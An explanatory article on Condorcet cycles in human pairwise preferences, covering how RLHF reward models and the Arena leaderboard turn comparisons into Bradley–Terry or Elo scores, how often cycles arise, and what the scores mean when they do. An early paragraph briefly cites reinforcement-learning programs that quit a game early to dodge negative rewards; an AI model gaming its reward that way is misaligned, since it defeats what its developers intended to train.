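# Choosing among AI policies when human pairwise preferences form cycles

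## Pairwise comparisons, scores and cycles

A pairwise comparison is a judgement that one of two things is better than the other. Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect many such judgements by having people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The companies train their models on these picks, and public websites use such picks to rank models. Both normally reduce the picks to scores, one number for each answer or model, with higher numbers for better ones.

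Giving each answer a single score can capture majority preferences only if those preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose most people prefer answer X to answer Y, most prefer Y to Z, and most prefer Z to X. No scores can match all three preferences, and no answer beats both of the others. In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in elections. How much they matter for AI depends on how often they occur when people compare model outputs and on how developers handle them.

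### How comparisons train and rank models

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward for each attempt. A designer can write down the reward for chess, but nobody can do so for "a helpful answer", and a reward that is slightly wrong can lead to bad behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions programs that learned to quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are much better at recognising a good answer than at defining one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that difference. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two groups that independently proposed, in 2011, to infer a program's objective from comparisons instead of numbers.

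*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual recipe, which has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. Then they have it write several answers to each prompt, ask people to compare them, and fit a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In practice, they repeat this loop many times. Halpern and colleagues note that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward between two answers can shift a lot of probability from one to the other, so small errors in the scores can cause large errors in the finished model.

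People ranked between four and nine answers at a time for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built this way, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, which cannot form a cycle even if the rater would have produced one by judging each pair separately. Direct preference optimization, a newer method, trains the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains, but its derivation still assumes one underlying score per answer.

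The best-known public ranking is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the voting options as A, B, tie, and both bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over marks out of ten because they could not hold a large group of strangers to one grading standard. They had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and the total had passed 82 million by the middle of 2026, according to the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*.

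### Majorities and cycles

A language model draws its answer to a prompt at random from many possible ones, some more likely than others. A *policy* is a trained AI system viewed as a rule that assigns, for each prompt x, a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y.

The *win rate* of one option over another is the share of comparisons in which people prefer it, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. The *margin* of A over B is the win rate of A over B minus the win rate of B over A, so a win rate of 0.60 gives a margin of 0.20. A beats B by majority if this margin is positive. The *majority relation* is the full list of which option beats which. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option by majority. A *majority cycle*, or Condorcet cycle, is a loop in which each option beats the next by majority and the last beats the first.

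Condorcet's example needs only three voters. Here the voters are raters who have read three answers to one prompt, such as a request to explain how a mortgage works. Answer X is short, Y is thorough, and Z works through an example.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Rater 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Rater 3 | Z | X | Y |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, raters 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and raters 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. Each majority is two to one, and together the majorities form a cycle, although no single rater's preferences do. The winner then depends on which answers are offered. X wins if Z is left out, Y wins if X is left out, and Z wins if Y is left out.

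An answer can still rank first when others form a cycle. If a fourth answer beat each of X, Y and Z, it would be the Condorcet winner, and the cycle would affect only the places below it.

### Where a cycle can come from

A single rater can be inconsistent. Reports of this go back at least to the psychologist Amos Tversky in 1969, whom Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, cites along with later cases from e-sports. One way it can happen is with a rater who ignores small differences in accuracy and goes for the shorter answer, but lets a large difference in accuracy decide. Take three answers, each a little shorter and a little less accurate than the one before. The rater prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because each is shorter. Between the first and the third, though, the gap in accuracy is too wide to ignore,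 and the first wins. (A rater who merely slips now and then is a different matter. Slips add noise, and with enough repetitions they average out.)

Pooling raters' votes can also produce a cycle even when each rater is perfectly consistent. Condorcet described this case, which requires real disagreement among the raters about what makes an answer good.

A cycle can also arise when the raters agree about everything, because the results pool different kinds of prompt. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of programming, letter-writing and mathematics prompts, and everybody ranks three models A, B, C on programming, B, C, A on letters, and C, A, B on mathematics. Then A beats B on two thirds of the prompts, B beats C on two thirds, and C beats A on two thirds. This is Condorcet's paradox with kinds of prompt in place of voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues,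 2026) uses this similarity. It assumes that every user has one fixed ranking of the models, and it allows for preferences that vary with the task by counting the task as part of the user's "type". *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) likewise finds that the literature commonly explains cycles as a mixture of rankings that each contain no cycle.

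The practical situation depends on what causes the cycle, even if the mathematics is the same. If the cycle comes from differences between prompts, a developer could in principle please everyone by sending programming questions to A, letters to B and mathematics to C. If it comes from people who disagree about the same three answers, a majority would have preferred another answer whichever one is chosen. If it comes from an inconsistent rater, there may be no settled preference to satisfy.

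Win rates alone are not enough to tell which of these sources is at work. Haghtalab and colleagues give two cases with six models. In one, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the other, ten equal groups each hold a different ranking. Every pair of models has the same win rate in both cases. Separating the sources would require several votes from the same person, or votes from several people on the same prompt, but the early Arena data averaged fewer than three votes per user.

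Chance can also produce a cycle in the data when the population's preferences have none. With 1,000 votes on a pair, the 95% interval around a win rate near one half is about 3 percentage points either way; with 100 votes, it is about 10. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes across all of a model's opponents before the model is listed on the leaderboard. With fifty opponents, that would average twenty votes per pair.

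### Cycles among responses and cycles among policies

A comparison of answers to one prompt is a comparison at the *response level*. A comparison of whole models over many prompts is at the *policy level*, and it is an average of the first kind. Write P(y over y′ | x) for the share of people who prefer response y to response y′ on prompt x. The win rate of policy π over policy π′, in the definition that Halpern and colleagues use, is then

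The probability that people prefer policy π to policy π′, written P(π over π′), is the average of P(y over y′ | x), the probability that they prefer response y to response y′ for prompt x. The average is over prompts x, with y drawn from π and y′ from π′.

Averaging over prompts can create cycles or remove them. The models that were good at programming, letters and mathematics formed a cycle at the policy level, though no single prompt had one. Now suppose that on half the prompts most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and on the other half the majorities are reversed, with the same margins. Every prompt then has a cycle, but the three policies tie when averaged over all prompts.

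Policies can form a cycle even with one prompt and one consistent rater. Suppose the rater ranks nine possible answers from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). Each policy picks among three answers with equal probability: policy A gives 2, 4 or 9, policy B gives 1, 6 or 8, and policy C gives 3, 5 or 7. A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings of their answers, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. The cycle arises because the policies are random and a win rate measures how often one answer is better, but not how much better.

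Cycles among models and cycles among answers to the same prompt therefore need separate evidence. Arena's visitors write their own prompts and see two answers to each, so their votes can show cycles among models but hardly ever among answers to the same prompt. Detecting cycles among answers requires judgements on at least three answers to one prompt.

### An example with four policies

Suppose a developer has four candidate policies, A, B, C and D, and has collected enough comparisons that sampling error is negligible. Each entry below is the row policy's win rate against the column policy.

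| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| **B** | 0.40 | – | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| **C** | 0.55 | 0.30 | – | 0.90 |
| **D** | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | – |

A beats B by a margin of 0.20, B beats C by 0.40, and C beats A by 0.10, so the three form a majority cycle. D loses to all three. A, B and C each lose to exactly one rival, so there is no Condorcet winner, and the majorities alone do not determine which policy the developer should release.

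### One score per option

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had worked out much the same mathematics for chess tournaments in the 1920s. Each option has one score s, and

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))).

A's win rate is one half when the scores are equal and climbs towards 1 as A's lead grows. The log-odds of a win (the logarithm of the win rate divided by the loss rate) equal the difference between the two scores. A reward model normally uses the same formula with a score r(x, y) that depends on the prompt x and the response y. Developers adjust the network to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this procedure and calls the formula a useful approximation that often works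 well.

An *Elo rating*, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, is a running version of the same idea. Before each comparison, the ratings R imply an expected result for A:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)).

After the comparison, A's rating becomes R(A) + K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If A is rated 1200 and B is rated 1000, E is 0.76. With K at 20, A then gains about 5 points for a win and drops about 15 for a loss.

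Arena first published Elo ratings. It switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). Chiang and colleagues explain that Bradley–Terry scores are better for statistical estimation because they are fitted to all the votes at once. Arena has since refined its method. For example, its *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded a correction in May 2026 for voters in one type of battle who favoured the answer on the left. Each model still gets a single score. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, the top two models on the general leaderboard were versions of Google's Gemini 4, at 1527 and 1520, as IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported. On Elo's scale, a seven-point lead means an expected win rate of 51%.

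Such scores rule out cycles. If A beats B and B beats C, A's score must be higher than B's, and B's must be higher than C's. A's score is then higher than C's, so C cannot beat A. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter still, because the difference between two scores also determines how often one policy is preferred to the other. In the example, A over B at 0.60 and B over C at 0.70 would together require A over C at 0.78, but the actual figure is 0.45. The log-odds provide another check. Under the model, each is a difference of scores, so they must add up to zero around the loop. The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.405, 0.847 and 0.201, which add up to 1.453. Fitting software will still return four scores for this table, but what they mean is a separate question.

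### Assumptions weaker than a score

Several assumptions are stronger than "no cycles" but weaker than "one score per option", and Okahara and colleagues rank them by strength. These assumptions apply to any three options where A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time.

- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: A beats C at least half the time.
- *Moderate stochastic transitivity*: A's win rate over C is at least as high as the lower of the other two win rates.
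- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: A's win rate over C is at least as high as the higher of the two.
- *One score per option*: every win rate is a fixed increasing function of the difference between two scores. Bradley–Terry is the special case with the formula above.

Each assumption implies the ones before it. A ranking needs only the weak version, because it guarantees an order, possibly with ties, that agrees with every majority. Scores need a much stronger assumption, and the four policies show how scores can fail even without a cycle.

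| Policies | Win rates | What holds |
|---|---|---|
| C, A, D | C over A 0.55, A over D 0.60, C over D 0.90 | One score per option is possible, but not Bradley–Terry, which would put C over D at 0.65 |
| A, B, D | A over B 0.60, B over D 0.60, A over D 0.60 | Strong stochastic transitivity, but no scores |
| B, C, D | B over C 0.70, C over D 0.90, B over D 0.60 | Weak stochastic transitivity only |
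| A, B, C | A over B 0.60, B over C 0.70, C over A 0.55 | None of them |

The majorities among B, C and D rank B first, C second and D third, but no one-score model fits the win rates. B does better against C than against D, which implies that C scores lower than D, but C beats D nine times out of ten, which implies that C scores far higher. A, B and D also conflict with a one-score model, though less obviously, because A and B do equally well against D and so should have the same score, yet A beats B.

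A bad fit of the Bradley–Terry model is therefore not evidence of a cycle. A test that fails to find cycles also does not show that there are none. Toyoda points out that statistical tests in this area usually start from the assumption that weak stochastic transitivity holds and look for evidence against it, so they can miss a violation when there are too few data. Toyoda's own test starts from the assumption that weak stochastic transitivity fails, and accepts a ranking only when the comparisons are clear enough to rule out a failure in every set of three options.

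## What probability theory predicts about the frequency of cycles

A count of cycles in real data means little without some idea of how many to expect. The usual baseline in voting theory is *impartial culture*, which assumes that each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. The assumption is unrealistic, but it allows exact answers and makes it easier to see how real preferences differ.

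### Three raters and three answers

Three answers X, Y and Z have six possible rankings, so three raters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. For X to beat Y, Y to beat Z and Z to beat X, at least two raters must hold each of these three preferences, which requires six votes in all. A consistent rater can hold at most two of the three, so every rater must hold exactly two, and no two raters can reject the same one. Only the rankings in Condorcet's example (XYZ, YZX and ZXY, one per rater) meet these conditions, and they can be assigned to three raters in six ways. The cycle in the opposite direction adds six more combinations. If all 216 combinations are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is therefore 12/216, or 5.6%.

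The same counting limits how strong a cycle can be. If every rater is consistent, the three win rates around a cycle of three cannot add up to more than 2, however many raters there are. If the three rates are equal, each can be at most two thirds, and Condorcet's example reaches that limit.

### More raters and more options

More raters make a cycle slightly more likely under random rankings. The chance is 8.7% with 101 raters and approaches 8.8% as the number grows. To see why, take X's two contests, against Y and against Z. Each is a fair coin flip on its own, but they tend to go the same way. A rater who puts X first (one third of raters) favours it in both, a rater who puts X last (another third) favours it in neither, and only the remaining third split. This gives a correlation of 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. With many raters, X's two margins follow a joint normal distribution with that correlation,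 and the chance that both are positive is

1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) = 0.304.

Y and Z have the same chance of winning both their contests, and only one option can win both, so a Condorcet winner exists with probability 3 × 0.304 = 0.912. The majorities form a cycle in the other 8.8% of cases. If the three majorities were independent coin flips, they would form a cycle 25% of the time, so the consistency of individual raters removes about two thirds of the cycles.

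The argument extends to n options. The chance of a winner is n times the chance that n − 1 normal variables, each pair with correlation 1/3, are all positive. Niemi and Weisberg worked out the limit in 1968, according to Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*. Evaluating the formula gives these figures:

| Options | Chance that no option beats all the others |
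|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% |
| 7 | 36.9% |
| 10 | 48.9% |
| 20 | 68.1% |
| 50 | 84.3% |

*Condorcet Winner Probabilities* contains a proof that the chance of a winner falls with every option added and eventually tends to zero.

Unlike elections, annotation projects often have few raters and many options. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* (Sauermann, 2022) proves that, for a fixed odd number of raters, 2k − 1, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/k) as the number of options, n, grows. With three raters, the chance is close to 2.78/√n for large n, which is roughly a quarter with 100 options and 9% with 1,000.

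### A cycle somewhere and no winner at the top

These figures concern only whether some option beats all the others. Cycles lower down are far more common because there are many sets of three options in which one can occur. Ten options contain 120 such sets, each with an 8.8% chance of forming a cycle, so random rankings produce between ten and eleven cycles of three on average, even though some option beats all the others about half the time.

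Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, turned this into a theorem about language models. Suppose that m raters each have a strict ranking of n responses to a prompt, with m and n at least 3, and that they draw their rankings independently and uniformly at random. Then

P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c1 · e^(−c2 · n),

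where c1 and c2 are positive constants that do not depend on the number of raters. For three raters, a short argument gives a bound of this kind. Divide the responses into separate groups of three. Under random rankings the groups are independent, and each has a 1 in 18 chance of a cycle, so the chance that all of them escape is (17/18)^(n/3). With 300 responses that is already down to 0.3%, and the argument ignores every set of three that cuts across the groups.

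If no pair ties, the absence of a winner implies a cycle, but a cycle can also exist among responses that all lose to a winner. With three raters, the probability of having no cycle falls exponentially in the number of responses n, while the probability of having a winner falls only like 1/√n. A developer who needs a full ranking should therefore expect problems with far fewer responses than one who needs only the best response.

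Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to raters who do not rank purely at random. In the *Luce model*, each response i has a positive weight λ(i). A rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The exponential bound still holds if all weights lie between two fixed positive numbers A and B, but c1 and c2 now depend on A, B and the number of raters.

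Under the Luce model, a rater prefers response i to response j with probability λ(i)/(λ(i) + λ(j)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the score. The population the raters come from therefore has no cycle, and a reward model could match every one of its win rates. Cycles appear only in the majority preferences of the m people on the panel. If the responses are fixed and have different weights, the probability of a cycle approaches zero as the panel grows. The theorem instead keeps the panel fixed and adds responses, so more of them fall within the same range of quality. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. Their theorem supports this for the preferences of a fixed panel, but much less for those of the public the panel represents.

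### When raters agree about something

With many raters, even a small difference in quality makes cycles very unlikely. Suppose one rater in five notices that X is better than Y and Y better than Z, and the other four rank at random. X then beats Y with 60% of the vote in the population. With three raters, the chance of a cycle is 5.0%, compared with 5.6% if all of them ranked at random. With 1,000 raters, it is below one in a million, because at least one margin of 0.20 or more would have to reverse by chance. Caizergues and colleagues discuss a more general case, the *Mallows model*, which assumes one true ranking. The probability of a voter's ranking falls exponentially with the number of swaps of adjacent options needed to turn it into the true one. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the top option in the true ranking is the Condorcet winner approaches 1.

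Liu and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of raters and bounded weights, the chance that any response beats every other by majority tends to zero as the number of responses grows, even if one response has a large advantage. With three raters, for example, a large enough set of rivals will include one that two of them happen to like better than the favored response.

Cycles can be ruled out even when raters disagree about quality, if their preferences are what the economist Duncan Black described in 1948 as *single-peaked*. Suppose answers differ only in length, and each rater has an ideal length and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. If the raters are lined up by ideal length, the middle rater's favourite beats every other answer, however much the raters disagree about the best length. The middle rater and everyone who wants something shorter prefer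 it to any longer answer, and together they are a majority. The same holds in reverse for any shorter answer. In each of the 12 cyclic combinations counted earlier, some rater puts the medium-length answer last, which nobody with single-peaked preferences does.

The guarantee no longer holds when preferences also depend on a second dimension, such as how technical the answer is, though cycles remain rarer than under random rankings. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) reports simulations with 15 voters whose preferences were based on distance in such a space. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with fifty. Under random rankings with many voters, a Condorcet winner exists 16% of the time with fifty options.

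Structure in voters' rankings can also make cycles more likely. Sauermann showed that random rankings are not the worst case, though many writers have treated them as such. If each voter is equally likely to hold the ranking XYZ, YZX or ZXY, three voters form a cycle 22% of the time, and a large electorate almost always does. With n options, the corresponding set of n rotated rankings gives the lowest possible chance of a winner.

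Raters do not have to be independent either. For example, they may have read the same guidelines. Caizergues and colleagues point out that one can often treat such raters as independent once the common influence is fixed, and then average over the possible influences. In a simulation that uses a simple version of this idea, Liu and colleagues drew the population shares of the six rankings at random and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. These cycles are in the population itself, so a larger panel would not remove them.

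### Any pattern of majorities is possible

In 1953 David McGarvey proved that consistent voters can produce any pattern of majorities. His construction adds two voters for each pair in which A should beat B. The first ranks A first, B second and the remaining options in some order. The second ranks the remaining options in the reverse order, then A, then B last. The two voters agree that A is better than B and cancel out on every other pair. Repeating this for all pairs of n options takes n(n − 1) voters. Twelve voters are enough to reproduce the majorities among the four policies A, B, C and D in the earlier example, each by seven to five.

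McGarvey's theorem covers which option wins each pairwise majority vote but not the margin, and the win rates around a cycle of three still cannot sum to more than 2. How often cycles occur depends on which rankings people actually hold.

### Cycles in elections

Elections provide the best-studied data. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, averaging about 1,730 respondents each. They converted respondents' ratings of up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale into rankings. Only Peru's 2011 presidential election lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also checked every set of three options and found cycles in 5 out of 8,099, whereas random rankings would have produced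 about 710.

Barbaro and Kurella attribute the gap to approximate single-peakedness. Almost every possible ranking appears in a large survey, so strict single-peakedness fails, but relatively few people rank the ideologically central option last. This protects against cycles even when the contests are close. In the 2017 Dutch election, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 15 respondents out of 938, and the VVD beat the green party by 8. Reversing both results would create a cycle, yet the finding that a winner existed held up when they resampled the respondents. Only 50 respondents put the greens first and D66 last, the ranking that would do most to reverse both results at once.

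Cycles are more common in polls with fewer voters. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, examined 10,354 of its non-political polls. He found cycles in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Larger polls may differ in other ways, such as the number of options, but random rankings would produce the opposite trend. The decline is what one would expect if most groups have an underlying order that is hard to detect from only a few votes.

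### Candidates that are close in quality

Voters usually choose among a few parties that they have had years to place on a left–right scale. A language model can write a thousand answers to one prompt, differing slightly in length, tone, detail and accuracy, and raters may not order them along a single scale. Developers also tend to discard the bad candidates before making careful comparisons, so the remaining ones are close in quality. If three people ranked a thousand such answers, the figures for random rankings might be roughly right. Cycles would then be practically certain, and an answer that beats all the others would be unlikely.

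Most of those cycles would be due to chance, and a panel of three other people would produce different ones. They would also matter little, because the wider population would be almost evenly split on each pair and would lose little whichever answer the developer chose. A cycle among three closely matched models near the top of a leaderboard can easily be noise too, because it takes roughly 10,000 votes on a single pair to distinguish an expected win rate of 51% from an even split.

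A cycle with wide margins and many votes, such as the one among policies A, B and C in the earlier example, cannot arise just because the policies are nearly equal. It requires that the ranking of the policies differ between groups of raters or kinds of prompt, and that these occur in suitable proportions. Probability theory does not predict how often this happens with AI systems, so the frequency has to be estimated from the vote logs and annotation studies.

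## What Elo and Bradley–Terry report when comparisons are cyclic

Fitting software returns a score for each of the policies A, B, C and D, even though A, B and C form a cycle. In the most symmetrical cycle, the scores give no information about which option beats which. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where all three moves get the same Elo rating. The ratings predict an even chance for every pairing, although paper beats rock every time. Three moves that always tied would get the same ratings. In a less symmetrical cycle the scores differ, and one can work out exactly what they measure.

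### Ranking by average win rate

If a developer compares every pair equally often and collects enough comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by their average win rate against all the others. The proof is short. The fit looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. At the best fit, a slight change to any one score brings no improvement, which happens only when each option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

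sum over j of P(i over j) = sum over j of 1 / (1 + e^(s(j) − s(i))).

Adding one half to both sides, as if option i had also tied with itself, makes the sum on the right cover all the options, including i. The sum is then the same increasing function of s(i) for every option, so an option with more total wins must have a higher score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo. They also point out that ranking by average win rate is an old voting method, the *Borda rule*, which gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that Elo ratings give the same order as average win rate in the long run if the pairings are uniformly random.

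The four policies show what this means in practice. The ratings below are Bradley–Terry scores on Elo's scale, with the average set to zero.

| | Average win rate, all four | Rating | Average win rate without D | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.550 | 28 | 0.525 | 12 |
| **B** | 0.567 | 37 | 0.550 | 23 |
| **C** | 0.583 | 46 | 0.425 | −35 |
| **D** | 0.300 | −110 | – | – |

With all four policies, the order is C, B, A, D. If the developer drops D, which nobody would release, the order becomes B, A, C. C falls from first place to last, although no win rate among A, B and C has changed. C was ahead only because it beats D 90% of the time, while A and B each beat D 60% of the time.

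Adding copies of a policy has a similar effect. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that adding copies of an agent can inflate the Elo rating of another agent that beats it. If the developer adds a second copy of B to the original four policies, A moves into first place, while adding a second copy of C instead moves B into first place. So any of the three policies in the cycle can come first, depending on which weaker or duplicate policies are in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, an alternative that copies cannot affect.

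An average win rate estimates how often people would prefer a model's answer to one from a randomly chosen rival. This is useful if the pool of rivals resembles the alternatives users have. It is less useful to a developer choosing among A, B and C, who has no reason to care how often each beats D.

For a reward model, the pool consists of the answers the developer sampled for a prompt. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and if each answer can be given any score, the reward ranks answers by their average win rate against that sample. If the language model tends to produce many paraphrases of one answer, that answer counts many times in the other answers' averages.

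### The choice of pairs

Leaderboards rarely compare all pairs equally often, since models join and leave at different times. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) studies how Elo behaves when the win rates are fixed but no set of scores can reproduce them. It describes the schedule of comparisons by the probability that each pair is compared next.

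Elo succeeds in one sense even when comparisons are cyclic. As long as the schedule connects all the players, directly or through others, there is exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero. Bradley–Terry would fit the same ratings to the same games. A player's Elo rating tends to fall if it is too high for their results and rise if it is too low. Hamilton and colleagues could not prove that the ratings settle into a stable distribution. Their result concerns the point that the ratings tend to move towards.

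It fails in another sense, because the final ratings depend on who plays whom as well as on how good the players are. Hamilton and colleagues prove that whenever the log-odds are not exact differences of scores, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings, however many games the players play.

Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairs to connect everybody. Such a schedule has no loops, so the ratings can match every win rate that it includes. For A, B and C there are three of these schedules:

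| Pairs compared | Fitted order |
|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B |

Each policy ranks first in one of the three fits. Nothing in the data contradicts any of these rankings, because each fit is missing the one comparison that would. A milder imbalance in the number of comparisons per pair can also change the order. If A–C makes up a tenth of the comparisons and the other two pairs share the rest equally, the fit ranks A first, whereas with equal numbers for all three pairs it ranks B first.

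Many rating systems choose pairings according to the current ratings, for example to match players of similar strength. The ratings and the schedule then affect each other. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that this feedback explains why other researchers found that ratings sometimes fail to converge with this kind of pairing.

Tang and colleagues show that an uneven schedule of comparisons can produce the wrong order even without cycles, under strong stochastic transitivity, where the correct ranking is unambiguous.

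### Splitting a table into scores and cycles

One score per policy cannot reproduce a cycle. The *Hodge decomposition*, which statisticians borrowed from geometry, shows how much of a table the scores leave out by splitting its log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they cannot. *The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) explains this through betting. If scores fit a table exactly, a run of results in one direction round a loop is as likely as the reverse run. For our three policies, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.231, while the chance of the three opposite results is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.054. The first run is 4.3 times as likely, and the logarithm of that ratio, 1.453, is the sum of the log-odds round the loop.

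With three options, the decomposition takes three steps:

1. Convert the win rates to log-odds, all in the same direction round the loop.
2. Add them up and divide the total equally among the three pairs. This is the cyclic part.
3. Subtract the cyclic part from each of the log-odds. What remains adds up to zero round the loop, so it is a set of score differences.

| | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
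|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.405 | −0.079 | 0.484 |
| B over C | 0.847 | 0.363 | 0.484 |
| C over A | 0.201 | −0.284 | 0.484 |
| Sum | 1.453 | 0 | 1.453 |
| Sum of squares | 0.923 | 0.218 | 0.704 |

The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up to the total. The cyclic part accounts for 0.704 of 0.923, or 76%. On its own, the cyclic part would describe three policies that each beat the next one in the cycle 62% of the time. The score part corresponds to scores of 0.147 for B, 0.068 for A and −0.215 for C.

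For a larger table with every pair present, each option's score is the average of its log-odds against all the options, counting zero against itself. The cyclic part is what remains of each pair's log-odds after subtracting the difference between the two options' scores. If some pairs are missing or have more comparisons than others, weighted least squares gives the scores instead.

These scores are close to the Bradley–Terry scores for the same three policies, which are 0.134, 0.067 and −0.201. They differ because the Hodge scores average the log-odds, while the Bradley–Terry fit matches total win rates. The gap is small when all win rates are near one half. Okahara and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry fit is not guaranteed to recover the score part, even from a perfectly balanced set of win–loss comparisons.

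A table can have a large cyclic part, or fit badly, without containing a majority cycle. B, C and D form no cycle, yet their loop sum is 2.64, well above the 1.45 for the three policies that do. Strang and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time and A beats C only 51% of the time. The cyclic part therefore measures how far a table is from the Bradley–Terry model. Finding out whether the table contains a majority cycle still requires checking whether each win rate is above or below one half.

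Sampling error also adds to the cyclic part, because random errors in the win rates rarely cancel around a loop. If n policies are equally good and each pair gets the same number of votes, all the observed differences are noise, and on average (n − 2)/n of the squared log-odds ends up in the cyclic part. That share is a third for three policies and 96% for fifty. A measured cyclic share therefore means little unless it is compared with the share that noise alone would produce. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) made this comparison for Arena votes and found a cyclic share of 4.2%, against an expected 2.5%.

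### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Xing also gives an example in which there is no cycle and every majority favours the better answer, but Bradley–Terry still ranks the answers wrongly. Three answers have true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. Averaging these as above and shifting the scores so that C has zero gives 8/3 ε for A and 10/3 ε for B, so the fit ranks B above A.

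When ε is 0.4, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 64%. B ranks first because of its large win over C, much as C ranked first among the four policies because of D.

Xing uses limited attention to explain why people would prefer B to C much more clearly than they prefer A to C, even if A is the best of the three. In the model, the log-odds equal the true difference in value multiplied by a factor for how easily raters can notice that difference, plus a term for biases such as a liking for whichever answer comes first. For instance, if C contains an error that B explicitly warns against, people who compare B with C would spot the error, while people who compare A with C might miss it. A win rate near one half can therefore mean that two answers are equally good, or that the difference between them is important but hard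 to see.

More votes of the same kind would not fix this. Xing proves that if the biases can differ from pair to pair, any set of true values is compatible with any set of win rates. Without such biases, the majority in each pair in Xing's model favors the option with the higher true value, and the error arises when the fit averages these majorities.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in an experiment where the right answer was known. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The steepness of the relation between the true difference and a person's choices varied sixfold across people. People also took longer when the difference was small, averaging 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences, so response times gave information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. The experiment makes the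 premise plausible, but it tested eyesight, and the reversal requires attention to vary between pairs of answers.

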